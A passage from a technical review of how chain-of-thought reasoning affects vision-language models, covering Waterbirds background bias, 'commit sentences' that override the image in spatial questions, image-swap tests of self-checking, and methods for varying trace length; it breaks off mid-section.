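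Irrelevant images can easily distract ordinary models even when they answer directly. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked three such models questions about one image while also showing them five irrelevant ones. Average accuracy fell by 13.3 points, compared with 3.2 points when the extra images were plain black. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 18 percent of its lost accuracy. The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the irrelevant images to the text tokens in the middle layers. This corrected 47 percent of the errors that the extra images had caused, but introduced errors in 5 percent of the answers that had stayed correct. Irrelevant visual information can therefore affect how a model represents the question before it writes anything.

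### Hard images or harmful reasoning

Long traces and wrong answers may also occur together simply because hard images cause both. Bae and colleagues have direct evidence of this. When they shrank their images, making them harder to see, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking produced longer traces and made more mistakes.

One test held difficulty fixed by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. Longer answers to the same question still tended to be less accurate. Differences between images can't explain this pattern, but a model that becomes confused in one attempt may write more as a result. The effect of mentioning a token budget in the prompt supports this explanation, since it made traces much longer than usual with almost no change in accuracy.

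The best evidence that reasoning itself does harm comes from their test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background sometimes suggests the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Matching background, without → with thinking | Conflicting background, without → with thinking | Conflicting background, thinking with foreground-directed prompt |
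|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.4 → 93.6 | 86.1 → 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 93.4 → 93.2 | 60.9 → 56.7 | 58.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 94.4 → 94.4 | 85.1 → 80.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and R1-OneVision | 93.6 → 93.9 | 81.4 → 63.0 | 66.3 |

Thinking barely changed accuracy when the background matched the bird, but lowered it by 4 to 18 points when the background conflicted. Image difficulty cannot explain this, because the thinking and non-thinking versions were tested on the same pictures. The two Qwen rows compare different checkpoints, so fine-tuning may account for part of their losses. Intern-S1-mini and GLM-4.1V used the same weights for both versions and still lost more than 4 points each. Their non-thinking versions also generated more than 200 tokens on average for the conflicting pictures, so the test compares more reasoning with less, rather than with none.

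*SpurLens* (2025) warns that models may make mistakes on Waterbirds because the pictures are artificial. This doesn't explain the pattern here, since thinking did no harm on the matching pictures, which are just as artificial.

The foreground-directed prompt recovered nearly all of the loss for GLM-4.1V, about half for Intern-S1-mini, and less than a fifth for the other two. It also lowered accuracy on images with matching backgrounds by 1.5 points for GLM-4.1V and 0.8 for Intern-S1-mini, which is expected if the background is often a useful clue. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that model outputs often explicitly mention relying on the surroundings in Waterbirds. It calls this reliance reasonable.

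Reasoning can therefore make a model rely more on irrelevant details without necessarily misdirecting its attention. Bae and colleagues did not measure which parts of the Waterbirds pictures the models attended to. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote that a bird flying over yellow flowers looked like a plover or similar shorebird, and that shorebirds are waterbirds. It then treated habitat as the deciding factor and answered "landbird". The model had interpreted the bird's appearance correctly but gave more weight to the flowers.

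## When a written statement replaces the image

In the Waterbirds example, the model described the bird correctly but then went wrong by writing that its habitat mattered more. Zhang argues that a single sentence also determines the answer in many short traces about spatial relations. Once a model has written that one object is in front of another, it takes its answer from that sentence and largely stops using the picture. On this account, reasoning helps or hurts depending on whether the sentence is more or less accurate than the model's direct answer.

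In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published work on "verbal overshadowing", in which describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues extended the idea to AI models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), which reports that chain-of-thought can reduce performance on tasks where thinking also makes people worse. Zhang treats the human effect only as an analogy. People in these experiments rely on their memory of a face, whereas a vision-language model still has the image in its input while it answers.

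### Checking the answer after every sentence

Zhang studied 15 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, focusing on seven ordinary models with up to 8 billion. The main tool, the forced readout, obtains an option letter in the same way as Zhang's direct answers, but can do so after any sentence of the trace. The probability of the correct letter measures how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop there. The "commit sentence" is where this probability falls below one half and stays below it.

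The most important pictures show two overlapping shapes. In a balanced set of 1,600 questions, neither size nor height in the picture indicates which shape is in front, so a model has to look at the overlap. Another 800 questions use twin scenes with opposite depth order, in which the front shape is never drawn larger. In a third set of 431 scenes, the front shape is always drawn larger, so a model can do well without noticing the overlap.

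Suppose a square partly covers a hexagon and the model is asked whether the hexagon is in front, so the correct answer is no. The sentences in this table are illustrative, but the numbers are averages for Qwen3-VL-8B on the balanced set. The averages cover traces that ended in a wrong answer and contained a false sentence before the commit sentence. Of 120 sampled failures, 70 contained such a sentence.

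| Latest sentence in the trace | Probability of the correct answer | Effect of swapping in the twin image |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a hexagon and a square. | 92% | 55 points |
| The hexagon overlaps the top of the square. | 92% | 53 points |
| So the hexagon is in front of the square. | 91 points lower than just before | under 1 point |

The second sentence already puts the wrong shape on top, but the model would still answer correctly if it stopped there. The third is the commit sentence, after which the model would answer incorrectly. In these traces, 71 percent of commit sentences contain an explicit depth word such as "in front", and more than half contain a word that marks an inference. Among the earlier false sentences, 11 percent contain a depth word and 6 percent contain an inference word.

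The change can be even more abrupt in individual traces. In one from Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of the correct option fell from 0.85 to 0.00 at a single sentence. For one pair of twin pictures, the same model's answer changed with the image when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it described the hexagon as "on top" and answered yes for both pictures.

The fall at the commit sentence follows from how Zhang defines that sentence, and selecting only failed traces also helps make the twin's effect vanish. The content of these sentences is better evidence. Across the seven models, 69 to 89 percent of commit sentences state a spatial relation, 10 to 32 points more than expected from their position in the trace.

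### Writing changes which cues count

When models answer directly, they often choose whatever is lower in the picture as the closer object. Four of the seven models did so on 85 to 96 percent of the balanced questions, where this shortcut is right only half the time, and their accuracy was 52 to 64 percent. Only Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo-7B-D, with accuracies of 79 and 88 percent, clearly used the overlap between objects to judge which was closer.

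Zhang estimated how much each cue changes the probability that a model says the shape asked about is in front. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, height shifted this probability by 92 percentage points in the direct answer but by only 19 in the relation written in the trace. Writing out the relation weakened the height shortcut in all 13 models tested. An equal weakening of every cue did not fit the results for any of the nine models Zhang checked, so writing did more than add noise.

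Weakening a shortcut can help or hurt. On the balanced set, the four models that relied on height gained between 0.6 and 4.8 points with a trace. On the 431 scenes in which size gives the answer away, five of the seven models lost between 8.4 and 25.8 points with a trace. These scenes are a stress test, so the result does not estimate ordinary losses. "Seeing right" may also overstate what the models did when they answered directly, since a model may have noticed only that one shape was bigger.

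The sentences that turned these traces were usually false. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, compared them with the images and found that 88.0 percent contradicted the image across the 431 scenes. The rate was 9.4 percent for similar sentences from successful traces. One person, Zhang, checked the two models' judgments on 30 sentences and agreed with them on 23 of the 24 that both Zhang and the models could label.

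In about 70 percent of the false relations, the model affirms the arrangement that the question asks about. When asked whether the hexagon is in front, for example, the model tends to write that it is. This suggests that the wording of a neutral question can influence what the model reports seeing, even without a false hint from the user.

But a trace can lower accuracy even when the model writes it before seeing the question. In a test closer to the human experiments, Zhang asked two models to describe the layout of the picture before asking them about depth. Accuracy on the balanced set fell by 7.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 14.9 for Molmo-7B-D. For each model, the judges could assess 37 of the descriptions that preceded errors. They found a false depth relation in 36 of those from Qwen3-VL-8B but in only 2 from Molmo-7B-D. False statements therefore explain the loss well for Qwen3-VL-8B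 but hardly at all for Molmo-7B-D.

To test whether a model still holds the correct depth order when it writes a false one, Zhang trained a small classifier on the internal vectors at the relation word, such as "behind". The classifier recovered the true order with 88 to 93 percent accuracy in three models. Much of that success may come from the preceding text, since the same kind of classifier reached 69 to 78 percent when the models processed a plain grey image with the same trace. The highest figure also belongs to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose direct answers on these questions are close to chance. Shifting the vectors toward the true order brought no net gain in accuracy, so the information may be present in a form that the model can't use.

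### Swapping the image under a finished trace

The central experiment keeps a model's own trace, removes its concluding sentence and swaps in the twin image. If the answer always followed the image, the effect would be 100 points. For Molmo-7B-D, the effect was 76.5 points when it answered directly and 8.9 with its trace. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 62.3 to 8.4. Across all seven models, the effect with a trace was between 2.0 and 8.9 points. The smallest drop, from 3.0 to 2.0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is uninformative because that model's direct answers barely depended on the image.

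The result was the same for photographs. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs used for left-or-right questions, which reverses the correct answer. Mirroring had an average effect of 69.6 points for direct answers and 3.4 points with the trace held fixed. The models had written 125 false relations about these photographs, and they never used the image to correct one. For photographs with cut-out objects pasted onto them, the twin reverses which object is on top, and the average effect fell from 20.5 to 3.0 points.

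The written statement replaces the image more gradually than these figures suggest. In successful traces by Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect of the twin fell from 47.1 to 26.9 points after the first true relation, and to 7.8 two sentences later. The result also depends on how much of the conclusion is deleted. Qwen3-VL-32B often spreads its conclusion over several sentences, and a stricter deletion rule raised the effect for this model from 0.1 to 24.2 points. That is still far below the 92.8 points for its direct answers, but some of its apparent insensitivity to the image came from parts of the conclusion that had not been deleted.

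The open models don't check their own text against the image when the two disagree. Following that text isn't a fault in itself, and the filler controls showed that text of the same length does little harm. In a similar test, three of six closed models followed the new image, and a fine-tuning pilot suggests that an open model can learn to do the same.

To test whether the sentences in a trace cause the answers, Zhang rewrote the first spatial claim and let the model continue. A true claim raised accuracy above direct answering by 14.3 to 34.9 points in five of six models, as expected, since the claim gives the answer away. Replacing the claim with a neutral sentence, a more informative test, left accuracy within 3.5 points of the unedited traces because the models wrote new errors at a similar rate. The first false sentence therefore reflects a tendency to err that would persist on a second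 attempt.

The wording of a statement also affects whether the model follows it. When Zhang replaced the commit sentence in failed traces by Qwen3-VL-8B with "The F is in front of the K", the model answered 96.4 percent correctly. With "The K has the F in front of it", which means the same thing, it answered only 33.6 percent correctly. After the less usual wordings, the model often restated its own false relation and followed that instead. A model seems most likely to follow plain statements of the kind it writes itself, which may help explain why Zhao and colleagues saw models depart from planted statements.

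### Wrong conclusions from true statements

A model can write a true relation and still give the wrong answer. Suppose it writes that F is in front of K, and the question is "Is K behind F?" The answer is yes, but the model has to reverse the relation to get there. When the written relation was true, conclusions were wrong on 29.5 percent of these converse questions, compared with 2.4 percent of questions that repeated the relation as written.

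Molmo-7B-D is the extreme case. After Zhang inserted a true statement that F was in front, the model correctly answered 99.0 percent of questions that used the same words as the statement, but 17.1 percent of those that asked the converse. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model was reversing the relation on most of the converse questions.

A model loses a question when its direct answer is right but its answer after a trace is wrong. The seven models lost a total of 3,014 questions on the three sets. The table shows how the traces for those questions ended, as a share of each model's losses.

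| Model | Losses | False relation | True relation, wrong answer | No relation stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 470 | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 365 | 64% | 22% | 15% |
| InternVL3-8B | 449 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 539 | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 541 | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 473 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 177 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| All seven | 3,014 | 57% | 24% | 20% |

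The overall figures combine models that fail in different ways. Nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's losses come from false relations, while most of Molmo-7B-D's come from the last step. The classification is also biased toward finding false relations, because if a wrong answer agrees with the text before it, that text must contain something false, whatever caused the error. The edits and image swaps are therefore stronger evidence than these counts that sentences cause the losses.

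With reasoning, the models also correctly answered 2,502 questions that they got wrong without it, and three quarters of those reasoning traces ended in a true relation. The net loss was 512 correct answers out of 19,817, or 2.6 points, which is far smaller than the number of answers that reasoning changed.

### A rule for gains and losses

Zhang turns the account into a formula. Let D be the accuracy of direct answers and W the accuracy of the last relation written before the conclusion. Let a_T be the share of true relations that the final answer agrees with, and a_F the share of false ones. Among questions where the trace states a relation, accuracy after the trace is

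W·a_T + (1 − W)(1 − a_F)

because the model is right either by following a true relation or by departing from a false one. Subtracting D gives the change that reasoning makes:

change = (W − D) + A, where A = (1 − a_F)(1 − W) − (1 − a_T)W

The first part compares the written relation with the direct answer. A is the effect of the concluding step, which is usually a cost.

On the balanced set, 93.0 percent of the relations that Molmo-7B-D wrote were true, while its direct answers to the same questions were 88.1 percent correct. Its accuracy would have risen by about 5 points if its final answers had always matched the relations it wrote. But they matched only 79 percent of the true relations, and A was −17.4 points, so accuracy fell by about 12 points overall. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking was far better at the concluding step. Its written relations were 8.4 points more accurate than its direct answers,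 and its accuracy rose by 8.2 points.

On photographs, the concluding step hardly matters. Zhang applied the rule to depth questions from two benchmarks, with 13 pairs of model and benchmark, and answers nearly always followed the written relation. W − D, the accuracy of the written relation minus that of the direct answer, predicted the actual change in accuracy with an average error of 1.3 points, compared with 6.5 points for always predicting no change. The written relation was less accurate than the direct answer in 11 of the 13 cases. For Phi-3.5-Vision on one benchmark, it was 22.6 points less accurate, and reasoning lowered accuracy by 23.0 points.

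Nearly half of the total error comes from one case. Molmo-7B-D should have gained 10.9 points on one benchmark but gained only 3.0, probably because 45 percent of its traces contained no depth relation to which the rule could be applied.

The rule is more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one, because calculating W requires the finished traces and the correct answers, and with those one can measure the change directly. The formula is true by definition. The empirical finding is that A is close to zero on these photographs, so almost all of the loss arises in the written relation. A supporting test took the answer mechanically from the last written relation instead of from the models' conclusions. Compared with direct answering, this gained 4.0 points on the balanced set but lost 5.4 on the photographs, where the relation was already wrong.

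The evidence covers spatial questions, nearly all with two options, and prompted traces of at most 512 tokens. Even Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which could write up to 4,096 tokens, mostly wrote short traces. A trace of several thousand tokens may state many relations and revise some of them, and the last relation stated may then matter less. A geometry problem has no single relation that determines the answer.

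The large losses on drawn shapes do not carry over to spatial questions in general. On 767 questions about natural images that Zhang set aside for testing, the seven models' scores changed by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Averaged across eight models, scores fell by 7.2 points on depth questions from one benchmark and rose by 8.6 points on questions about which object is higher.

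### When text is the better source

If answers follow written statements, accurate statements should help a model that reads the image poorly, as they did in the block-counting study. There, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples raised the share of objects with every colour counted correctly from 3.0 to 68.6 percent. When asked which colours were the most common, the fine-tuned model was right 35.0 percent of the time from the images and 74.2 percent of the time when given its own counts as text.

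Poor counting cannot explain that gap. On objects where all of its counts were correct, the model named the most common colours correctly 99.4 percent of the time from the text and 40.8 percent from the images. It could evidently produce the counts when asked, but did not use them for a related question unless they were written out. The question is easier with the counts supplied, though, because the model only has to compare a few numbers. The experiment shows that an accurate intermediate statement can help, but not that the statement made the model ignore the picture.

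In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme gap with the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues, such as animals with an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 4.2 percent of the counting questions correctly from the image, and all of them when a sentence stating the count replaced the image. The second figure mostly confirms that the model can read, so a separate test is more informative. When asked to draw a box around every instance of the feature being counted, the model drew the right number of boxes for 28.6 percent of the pictures, but it both drew the right number and answered correctly for only 2.1 percent. Placing the model's own boxes in the prompt before the question corrected this failure when the boxes were right. As with the colour counts, the model used what it had found once it was in the text.

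Written observations don't always control the answer. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. Even when told to list the possible objects first, the models committed to a single answer in 10 to 85 percent of the ambiguous cases, depending on the model. In many of these responses, the model had just listed more than one valid object.

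The written relation in Zhang's traces already contains the answer to the depth question, but a list with a red car and a blue car leaves open how to respond to an ambiguous question. The list does not contradict the answer "red", and the singular in the question encourages the model to choose one. When Dai and colleagues only marked the candidates in the picture, four of the five models still gave a single answer at least 90 percent of the time. When they also told the models to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted and then decide, the rate of unwarranted single answers fell to 12 percent or less on their main set.

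## Models that say they are looking again

A false statement in a reasoning trace would do less harm if the model then checked it against the picture. Thinking models often write phrases such as "let me check the image again". To test whether models look again after writing such a phrase, Shi and colleagues changed the picture just before the model continued. A model that rereads the image should find that the new picture contradicts its earlier reasoning.

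### Swapping the picture before the check

Their image-swap test, VisualSwap, uses 800 questions from four benchmarks of mathematics and expert-level problems. For each question, annotators used Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to make a version of the picture with a detail changed so that the correct answer is different. In one pair, an angle changes from 50 degrees to 60. Five volunteers each looked at 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

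The model first reasons about the altered picture. The researchers then replace it with the original and add the promise to check the figure. They count the final answer as correct only if it fits the original.

In the example with the angle, one model kept using 60 degrees after the swap. All 15 models lost accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, first when a model is given only the second picture and then after the swap.

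| Model | Instruct variant | Thinking variant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 76.0 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5 → 49.6 | 81.1 → 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 84.9 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 88.8 → 34.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 → 21.4 | 69.8 → 27.4 |

The Instruct variant of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 17.9 points and the Thinking variant lost 48.3. The 235B Thinking model lost 54.6 points, more than the smaller Thinking models, and Shi and colleagues conclude that size does not help. But the 8B, 32B and 235B Thinking models had nearly the same accuracy after the swap. The larger ones lost more because they did better on the second picture alone. Among the Instruct models, the 32B and 235B versions scored about 15 points higher after the swap than the 8B version, so size may have helped there.

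Models did worse the more of the old trace they kept. The 235B Thinking model averaged 67.5 percent with the first quarter of its trace, 40.8 percent with three quarters and 34.1 percent with all of it. Thinking variants may therefore do worse partly because their traces are longer and contain more statements about the first picture.

Two further experiments rule out simple explanations for the missed changes. The first tested whether the pictures in each pair were too similar for a quick second look to reveal the change. When the researchers swapped in a completely unrelated picture, the 235B Thinking model detected the swap in only 35.6 percent of cases, compared with 70.4 percent for the Instruct variant. The second tested whether the added sentence caused the failures by being out of place. This time the researchers swapped the picture where a model had written "wait" or something similar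 by itself. The 235B Thinking model did about as badly, at 35.3 percent, and the 8B Instruct model did worse than with the added sentence.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of the phrase, because the models never continued without one. *Recompute or Reuse?* tests this effect on the same picture pairs by replacing the promise to check the figure with "Let me continue the reasoning." After a complete trace, the promise made no measurable difference to the models' answers. Across four Qwen3-VL models, the share of outputs with the new correct answer changed by at most 0.7 points. For the 8B Thinking variant, it was 15.8 percent with the promise and 16.4 percent without it.

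### When the user asks for another look

A user's request to look again had a much larger effect. Shi and colleagues ended the model's turn after its first answer, swapped the picture, and added the user message "Check the image again and re-examine." The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model | Second picture alone | Model's own phrase | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
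| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The 235B Thinking model recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy, so it could evidently read the new picture, but it may not have had to overcome its old reasoning to do so. Software uses a chat template to turn a conversation into model input, and some templates for thinking models delete the thinking part of earlier replies. If that happened here, the model had much less old text to follow, and the recovery would be weak evidence of the request's effect.

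According to the paper's appendix, the old trace stays in the conversation, and the two conditions differ only in where the turns begin and end. However, the experiments used each model's official template, and the paper does not report checking what text the template kept. The paper's attention measurements suggest that the contexts may have differed. If the text before the intervention was the same in both conditions, attention to the image over the preceding 100 tokens should be the same too. In one layer of the 235B Instruct model, the scores were close, at 1.23 with the phrase and 1.13 with the request, but for the Thinking variant they were 1.10 and 0.50. This gap isn't clear evidence that the template deleted the old trace, because deletion would shorten the context, which should raise the image's share of attention.

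The same doubt applies to the tests of which part of the request matters. With the markers for a new user turn inserted but no message between them, the 235B Thinking model's accuracy was only 37.9 percent. With an oddly worded warning about an "image hash mismatch" inserted in the model's own text, it was 47.8 percent. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model needs both a new turn and a meaningful request. But the template might have removed the old trace in the full two-turn test, whereas inserting markers directly into the text would leave it in place. Deleting the trace would therefore produce the same pattern.

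The Instruct models are better evidence that the request itself helps. They have no separate thinking part for a template to delete, yet the 235B version regained 16.6 of the 19.8 points it had lost, and the 8B version regained about half of its loss. The size of the effect on Thinking models will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test and confirms that the full trace is still there.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure of self-checks to insufficient visual attention, because attention to the image rises more after a user's request than after the model's own phrase. But for the 235B Thinking model, much of that difference comes from the lower starting point before the request. Averaged over the four layers they report, attention rose from 0.95 to 1.64 after the phrase and from 0.49 to 1.96 after the request. The final levels differ by about a fifth, while accuracy differs by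 51 points, so the amount of attention seems unlikely to explain most of the accuracy gap.

Doubling the attention weights on the image after the swap raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6 to 54.8 percent, recovering a little under half of the loss.

### Reusing evidence from the old trace

If models don't read the new picture, their answers must come from something else. *Recompute or Reuse?* tested which parts of the old trace matter in 16 models. It kept only picture pairs for which a model answered correctly when it saw each picture alone, leaving 4,159 combinations of model and question. Each model had therefore already shown that it could solve the second problem.

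They divided the sentences of each old trace into evidence and the rest, then removed one group or the other before the model continued. In the control, they removed about as much text as the evidence sentences contained. The table gives averages in percent. Rows add up to slightly more than 100 because a few outputs matched both answers.

| Old trace | New answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
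| Complete | 14.3 | 78.8 | 8.4 |
| Other sentences removed | 15.8 | 77.1 | 8.6 |
| Evidence sentences removed | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.5 |

Removing the evidence raised the share of new answers by 43.76 points over the control, and the share rose in every model. It also multiplied the per-token likelihood of the new answer relative to the old one by about eight, whereas removing the stated final answer changed that ratio by only 8 percent on average. The models were evidently doing more than copying the last line. Reversing the order of the evidence sentences also weakened their effect, but raised the share of new answers by only 5.8 points.

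The researchers used automatic rules that counted a sentence as "evidence" if it contained a number, an equals sign, or a word from a list that included "line", "left", "so", "because" and "answer". In a mathematics trace, that could be nearly every sentence with any content. The result shows that the substance of the trace matters more than its filler, but not that visual observations matter more than the deductions built on them. The rules may also leave too little other text for the control to remove an equal length.

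Absolute rates also vary widely between the paper's experiments. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct switched to the new answer on 70 percent of its pairs in one experiment and 49.5 percent in another. In the removal experiment, removing the evidence lowered the rate of old answers by 73 points, so the model must have given the old answer at least 73 percent of the time under the control condition. The comparisons within each experiment are more trustworthy than any single estimate of how often models fail to update.

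Old evidence can still affect a model's answer after the model has corrected itself. In cases where a model had already given the new answer, the researchers removed the evidence sentences from its new reasoning and let it continue. The old answer then appeared in 69.0 percent of outputs, compared with 9.8 percent when the new evidence stayed in. When the context had never included an old trace, the same removal raised the rate only from 1.3 to 7.2 percent. The models had access to the new picture throughout, but they tended to follow whatever written evidence was left.

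An old answer can also carry over into a new calculation. The researchers asked some models a follow-up question, such as to double the previous quantity. Models that had stuck with the old answer based the new result on it 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when they had no old trace. Models that had corrected themselves almost never carried the old value over, though they made more errors of other kinds.

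### Blocking access to the old trace

The researchers then left the old trace in the conversation but prevented the model from using it. They added a user message asking the model to answer from the current image alone, and blocked attention to the old trace from this message and the new reply. The block has to cover the message because its vectors could otherwise carry evidence from the old trace into the reply.

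Across five Qwen models, blocking access to the old text raised the share of new answers from 35.28 to 53.61 percent and cut the share of old answers from 39.22 to 3.67 percent. This is strong evidence that access to the old text causes models to repeat the old answer. The block is less effective as a remedy, because it lost the new answer in 17.6 percent of the cases where models had already reached it through ordinary self-checking.

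The user message without the block gave no reliable gain. The share of new answers rose by 3.0 points (95 percent interval −2.3 to +8.2), while the share of old answers rose by 19.5 points. This seems to contradict the large recoveries that Shi and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence that asking a model to look again doesn't work. The result comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they did not test with a user's request. It also relies on automatic scoring rules, which disagreed with a language-model judge on 26 percent of outputs in the wider study.

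With the block in place, 43 percent of outputs matched neither the old answer nor the new one. Nearly all of them should have been right. The block leaves a model with little except the image, the question and the request, much as if it were starting over, and the researchers had selected questions that each model could answer from scratch.

### Why so many outputs match neither answer

The most extreme case comes from another test in *Recompute or Reuse?*, in which a new user turn repeats the question after the swap. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer in 22.6 percent of cases and the old one in 7.0 percent, so about 70 percent of its outputs matched neither. The paper does not explain why. If the conflict between text and image were the cause, we would expect the model to give one of the two answers more often.

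The most likely explanation is that many outputs stopped before reaching an answer. The researchers limited outputs to 256 tokens in the experiments with the attention block. The same model averaged 307 tokens on Zhang's simple two-way spatial questions, and competition mathematics takes longer. Even with the old trace blocked, 63 percent of its outputs matched neither answer, so the old trace can't be the main cause of those mismatches.

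Results from the other models also fit. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct and Gemma-4-31B don't write a long trace before answering, and when the researchers repeated the question in a new turn, only about 3 percent of Kimi's outputs and 8 percent of Gemma's matched neither answer. In a separate check across all 16 models, the researchers asked the same question again with no old trace in the conversation. More than 40 percent of replies matched neither answer, although every model had just answered it correctly.

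This explanation is unconfirmed because the paper does not state the token limit for the test with the 70 percent figure or break down the unmatched outputs. A badly formatted answer that the judge failed to recognise would also count as unmatched. Rerunning the test with a limit of several thousand tokens would show whether the explanation is correct.

If outputs were cut off, the study underestimates how often thinking models update. A model can repeat an old answer in a sentence, but working out a new one takes hundreds of tokens, so a short limit removes new answers more often than old ones. Roughly three quarters of the 8B Thinking model's outputs that matched exactly one answer gave the new one. That is closer than 22.6 percent to the recovery that Shi and colleagues report after a user's request.

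### Counting visual and verbal checks

The swap tests measure what follows a self-check, but not how often models write one or what it concerns. In the four models that Shi and colleagues examined, 87 to 97 percent of outputs contained a phrase such as "wait", although the Instruct models wrote such phrases because a system prompt encouraged them to. Many of these phrases may concern a calculation rather than the picture.

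Jin and colleagues distinguished visual checks, such as doubting what an object is, from verbal ones, such as questioning an earlier assumption. They cut each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label whether each part contained either kind. In reasoning models, visual checks declined throughout the trace, while verbal checks became more common until about the middle and then declined. The reasoning model QVQ-72B-Preview wrote more checks of both kinds than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which had no comparable reasoning training.

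The decline in visual checks may result from how they were labelled. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count plain description as a visual check too, with the example "There seems to be a red circle next to the box". Traces usually start by describing the picture, so this rule would produce a decline even if statements questioning or revising an earlier reading were equally frequent throughout. Counting only those statements would be more informative.

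Jin and colleagues also covered crucial parts of some pictures with a mosaic. The models then wrote both kinds of check more often, so they don't write them purely out of habit. But they often answered anyway instead of saying that the picture didn't contain the information, so a model can apparently detect a problem with an image and write about it without acting on it.

Conversely, a model can use the image to correct its text without saying so. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) began the traces of ten reasoning models with a false statement about the picture and let the models continue, much as Zhao and colleagues had done. More than half of the traces that recovered used the correct fact without mentioning the false statement. Counting how often models say they are looking again therefore gives a poor estimate of how often they consult the image.

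### From swapped pictures to ordinary errors

In ordinary use, the picture doesn't change between the first look and the second, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on what it already wrote. Suppose it reads a detail correctly 90 percent of the time, and a second look would be equally accurate and independent of the first. Each reading would be the only correct one in 9 percent of cases, so always keeping the first would be as accurate as always adopting the second. Swapping the picture between looks makes the first reading less reliable, because a correct reading of the first picture is wrong for the second.

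The drop after a swap therefore measures how strongly a model relies on its own text, not how many ordinary mistakes it would correct by rechecking the image. The model may also repeat a misreading when it rechecks the same image, if the detail is too small or the image encoder has lost it. Still, a self-check can correct a misreading only if the model can revise its text based on the image, and the swap tests show that it often can't.

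*Recompute or Reuse?* also tests whether models can correct mistakes they made without any swap. The models retried original benchmark questions they had answered incorrectly, with or without the mistaken trace in context. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct corrected 34.7 percent of its errors with the old trace and 52.9 percent without it. The Thinking variant corrected 20.8 percent with the trace and 46.1 percent without it. Across four models, keeping the trace lowered the correction rate by 18 to 26 points.

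This is the most relevant evidence for ordinary use, but it covers only questions that a model first got wrong. Anything that makes a model repeat its answer will look harmful in such a sample. The same tendency would also keep a model from carelessly changing correct answers, and the researchers did not measure how many correct answers a model would lose by starting afresh. Some of the errors may also be faulty arithmetic, which looking at the picture again wouldn't fix.

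Lyu and colleagues avoided the swap by a different method, which also tested how well models recover from a false statement in their own trace. They used questions that each model could answer without help. On photographs, models answered 94.3 percent correctly when the trace had a neutral opening, but only 49.8 percent when it had a false statement about the relevant detail. When a written description replaced the photograph, models overcame the false statement 86 percent of the time, so they were far better at checking their text against other text than against a photograph. After a false statement, they answered 69.1 percent correctly on charts and 77.6 percent on rendered mathematics problems.

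They then added "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false statement. This raised all ten models' accuracy on photographs by 2 to 15 points. The phrase may have worked better here than after a swap because it referred to one specific claim and came before the model had reasoned from that claim. When the false statement began with "Looking at the image", which implied that the model had already looked, all ten models followed the image less often on photographs.

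The promise to check had mixed results on charts and mathematics, from a gain of 29.5 points to a loss of 14.5. It also led models to reject true statements. On charts, they kept an average of 89 percent of their correct answers when a true statement came before the promise. Lyu and colleagues had selected questions that the models answered correctly after the true statement alone, so sampling a second answer would by itself cause some loss. With a neutral opening, the models kept 96 percent on the full set of charts, which suggests that the promise accounts for much of the remaining loss.

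## Reasoning budgets, early stopping and deciding when to think

A model that rarely corrects its own reasoning trace might do better with a shorter one. Most comparisons of a full trace with no trace can't show whether reasoning does harm from the start or helps up to a point and then does harm. Experiments that vary the reasoning budget can show this, as long as the method of changing the trace's length doesn't itself affect accuracy.

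### Ways to change the length of a trace

The simplest method is a hard limit, which stops the trace after a fixed number of tokens. An experimenter can then count the unfinished response as wrong, or close the trace and make the model answer from what it has written. Tian and colleagues took the second approach.

Liu and colleagues lengthened traces by letting a model write up to 4,096 tokens, stopping it, and appending the word "Wait" so that it would continue. This changes the content of the trace as well as its length, because the new text starts with an expression of doubt about the old.

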